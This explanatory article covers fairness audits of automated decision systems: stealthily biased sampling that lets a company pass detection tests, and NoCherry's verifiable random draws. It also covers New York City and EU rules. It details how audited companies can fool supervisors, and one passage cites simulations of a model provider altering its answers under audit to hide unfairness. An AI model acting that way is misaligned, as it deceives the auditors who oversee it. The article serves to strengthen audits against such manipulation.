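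The supervisor runs seven tests, based on the KS statistic, the Wasserstein distance, maximum mean discrepancy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how common each kind of record is in two datasets. Some tests use whole records, and others use only the group and the decision. For most of them, she draws many random samples from the full data and flags the disclosed sample if it is further from the full data than 95% of the random samples are.

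Lafargue and colleagues took the company's role, altering seven datasets in eight ways and drawing 100 samples from each altered version. They began with a target of perfect fairness and lowered it until at least one sample passed all seven tests. The table gives the highest ratio they achieved.

| Dataset | True ratio | Best undetected, 10% sample | Best undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
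| Adult | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no improvement |
| Bank fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The company could reach a ratio of 0.8 undetected on only three of the seven datasets. Two of these, the income and travel-time data, started close to the threshold and needed only small changes. In the third, the bank-fraud data, only about 1% of cases are positive, so a 10% sample of 2,000 records has only about 20 positive cases, and swapping a few of them can change the ratio a lot. When positive decisions are this rare, an auditor should set the minimum sample size by how many positive decisions she expects the sample to contain.

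Much of the distortion that the supervisor misses is no larger than chance could produce. The Adult test used 5,000 records, so a 10% sample has 500. Suppose a third of them are women, and 25% of the men and 7.5% of the women get positive decisions, which gives the true ratio of women's rate to men's, 0.30. The best of 100 honest samples would then have a ratio of about 0.5, or about 0.44 with a 20% sample. Some of these best samples would fail a test, but their ratios are close to the 0.54 and 0.42 that the cheating company achieved. Once a supervisor can test the decisions, elaborate selection seems to help a company little more than drawing many honest samples and keeping the best one.

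The seven tests would also flag some honest companies. If the tests were independent, an honest sample would fail at least one of them about 30% of the time. They overlap, so the real figure is probably lower, but a supervisor would still need stricter thresholds before accusing anyone.

Lafargue and colleagues also tried the original stealthily biased sampling on Adult. Of 10,000 samples, five passed all seven tests, all of them 10% samples. The highest ratio was 0.47. They acknowledge that the comparison disadvantages the method, because it can only aim for complete parity, not a smaller improvement. Fukuchi and colleagues also designed it to fool a detector who has no decisions to compare.

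The rerun casts some doubt on the method's advantage over case-control sampling on Adult. In the original output, the stealthily biased sample was slightly closer to the reference sample, at a Wasserstein distance of 23.6 against 23.9 for the case-control sample. When Lafargue and colleagues reran the code with newer software, it was slightly farther away, at 24.1 against 23.2. These appear to be single runs, so chance could explain the reversal, but the advantage seems modest.

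They mainly advise auditors to demand larger samples, which they consider the most effective way to limit manipulation. They also recommend combining several tests, because a sample that passes one may fail another. On three datasets, the Kullback–Leibler tests rejected every sample from five of the eight methods. Above all, the audited company should not be free to choose the sample, and the auditor should be able to see the full data or request more records.

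An auditor can also keep some of her evidence secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company can always appear both fair and honest if it knows what answers the auditor would consider plausible. They therefore advise auditors to collect their own labelled data and keep it private. The same applies to a reference sample, because a lender with a copy could choose its disclosed records to match it.

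Auditors who can query a model may have other options. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes simulations in which a provider changes its answers to hide half of its unfairness. The proposed audit design often roughly doubled the chance of detecting the deception compared with an ordinary audit of the same size.

### What an honest sample of 200 would show

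If the lender could not influence the draw, the auditor could rely on ordinary statistics. The lender's honest sample, with 70 approvals in group 1 and 50 in group 0, shows a gap of 0.2 with a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) ≈ 0.068.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 0.07 to 0.33. It excludes zero, so the auditor has good evidence that the lender approves group 1 more often, but she can't tell whether the gap is 7 percentage points or 33.

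She also can't tell whether the lender meets the 0.8 threshold, because the sample's disparate impact ratio is 0.71, with a 95% interval from about 0.57 to 0.90. With 2,000 records and the same approval rates, the interval for the gap would narrow to 0.16 to 0.24. The interval for the ratio would narrow to 0.66 to 0.77, which is entirely below 0.8.

These intervals describe the lender's treatment of applicants in general. If the auditor cares only about the 1,000 people who have already applied, the interval for the gap is slightly narrower, from 0.08 to 0.32, because the 200 records cover a fifth of them.

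### Committing to the data before the draw

The auditor still needs to know that the draw was honest. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, propose a procedure called NoCherry, in which the company fixes its full list of records before anyone knows which ones it will have to disclose. For the lender, it would work as follows:

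1. The lender combines each record with a secret random number and computes a short code, or hash, from the two. The code doesn't reveal the record, but if the lender later altered the record, the code would no longer match.
2. The lender signs the list of codes and registers it with several independent servers, which record the time.
3. A public randomness beacon, a network that jointly publishes an unpredictable number every three seconds, issues the number that selects the records. The signed list specifies in advance which of the beacon's future numbers will count.
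4. The lender discloses the selected records with their secret numbers. Anyone can then repeat the selection and check the codes. If a selected record is missing, the lender fails the audit.

The selection is unbiased as long as any colluding beacon operators are too few to control the beacon and at least one of the required servers is honest. The method builds on older practice, including election audits that use public random numbers to select ballots from a list fixed beforehand.

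The main danger is that a lender could register the same records several times in different orders, wait for the beacon's selection from each, and publish only the most flattering one. In an example from Karamuk and colleagues, 10 of 1,000 records are flawed and the beacon selects 100. A single draw has a 35% chance of missing all the flawed records. If the lender secretly makes five draws, the chance that at least one misses them all is 88%.

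A parity gap is just as vulnerable to repeated drawing. If the true gap is 0.2, about one in twenty random draws of 200 from the lender's 1,000 records would show a gap of 0.1 or less. A lender that secretly made twenty draws would have roughly a two-in-three chance of getting at least one such sample.

To prevent this, the lender and the auditor agree on a name for the audit in advance, and each server accepts only one list under that name. The auditor requires a receipt from every server they agreed on. But the lender learns the selection before the auditor does, so it could abandon a selection it doesn't like, blame a server failure and ask to start again under a new name. The auditor must therefore ask the servers herself what the lender registered. If she finds a list under the agreed name and the lender can't produce the full disclosure for it, the lender fails the audit.

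NoCherry can't show that the registered records are complete. Before registering its records, the lender could leave out 143 of the 250 people it refused in group 0. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 70%, and an honest draw from the remaining 857 records would make the lender look fair. The lender could even use stealthily biased sampling to decide whom to leave out. An independent count of applications would reveal that a seventh were missing. Karamuk and colleagues leave this check to the wider audit process, much as election officials check separately that their list of ballots is complete.

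The procedure also can't show that the registered records are true. If the lender invents an applicant before registering the list, her record will still match its code. To detect this, the auditor would have to contact some of the selected applicants or compare their records with another source.

Computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle, since a laptop computed the codes for 100,000 records in a fifth of a second. But Karamuk and colleagues have tested the procedure only on local servers, and they plan to use it first for private test questions in AI benchmarks. A fairness audit would also need someone to run the servers and someone with the authority to make companies take part.

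Even if the company provides an honest sample, it could later deploy a model that keeps the audited decisions unchanged and alters the others. By Verma and colleagues' lower bound, the lender could still raise the gap from 0.2 to 0.6 after an auditor had checked even the best-chosen 200 of its 1,000 records. Larger audits reduce the room for such changes but do not eliminate it.

### Certifying the sample or publishing the model

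Fukuchi and colleagues end their paper by calling for "additional social mechanisms" to certify the results of auditing tools, but don't say what these might be. Maehara is more pessimistic in his presentation. He concludes that, except in very extreme cases, a company can't demonstrate its fairness by showing a random sample, and he asks whether publishing the model itself is the only way.

His conclusion is right for a sample the company draws itself. But it is too strong for a sample drawn from a complete list using a public beacon, because that sample would have the statistical guarantees he attributes to truly random samples.

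Publishing the model would expose the paper's lender immediately, because anyone could read the bonus of 0.2 in its formula. With a more complicated model, outsiders would also need data on the applicants, since the parity gap depends on who applies. And they would have to confirm that the lender was using the published model. An outside draw from a complete list avoids the first of these problems and requires the company to reveal much less, so it seems a better candidate for the kind of mechanism that Fukuchi and colleagues wanted.

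### Who supplies the data in practice

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Detailed rules from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) took effect on July 5, 2023, according to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023).

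Under New York City's rules on automated employment decision tools, an employer may use a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, then divides each group's rate by that of the group with the highest rate. When there are two groups, this gives the disparate impact ratio. AGORA has an unofficial copy of the full text, *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023).

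The auditor must normally use historical data from the tool's actual use. In one of the rules' examples, the vendor gives her data it collected from several employers, and in another, the employer supplies the data. The rules bar her from having a job or a financial interest with the employer or the vendor, but they don't require her to draw the sample or check that the records are complete, so an independent auditor can still end up working from a hand-picked dataset.

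If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, an employer may use test data instead. The rules don't define the phrase or set a minimum number of records. The published summary must explain why the audit didn't use historical data and how the test data was generated and obtained. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. A careful auditor could therefore insist on the full records or a public random draw, but the rules don't require either.

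The public has even less data than the detector in the paper uses. An employer must publish the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and the selection rates and ratios. It doesn't have to publish individual records, so outsiders have nothing to compare with a reference sample. The ratios exclude applicants whose sex or race is unknown, and the summary only has to include the number of these applicants.

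In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called enforcement "ineffective", citing inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance and problems with how DCWP handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The law firm expects pressure for stricter enforcement. That could lead more employers to get a bias audit, but it would not change who supplies the data.

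The EU's AI Act comes closer to the arrangement in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*. Article 9 will require providers of high-risk systems to identify and reduce the risks themselves, and regulators known as market surveillance authorities can then intervene. Article 74 gives these authorities access to the datasets used to train, validate and test the systems. It doesn't list the decisions a lender makes once a system is in use, which a fairness audit needs. An authority may be able to obtain those records under other powers.

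None of these studies or reviews documents a company using stealthily biased sampling in a real audit. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention two disputes over Meta's work with outside researchers, but attribute neither to biased sampling. One was about inconsistencies in data that Meta supplied, and the other was about differences in Facebook's recommendation algorithm before and during a study. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that companies don't use the method, because a successful fake would be hard to recognise, especially for an auditor who never sees the full data.
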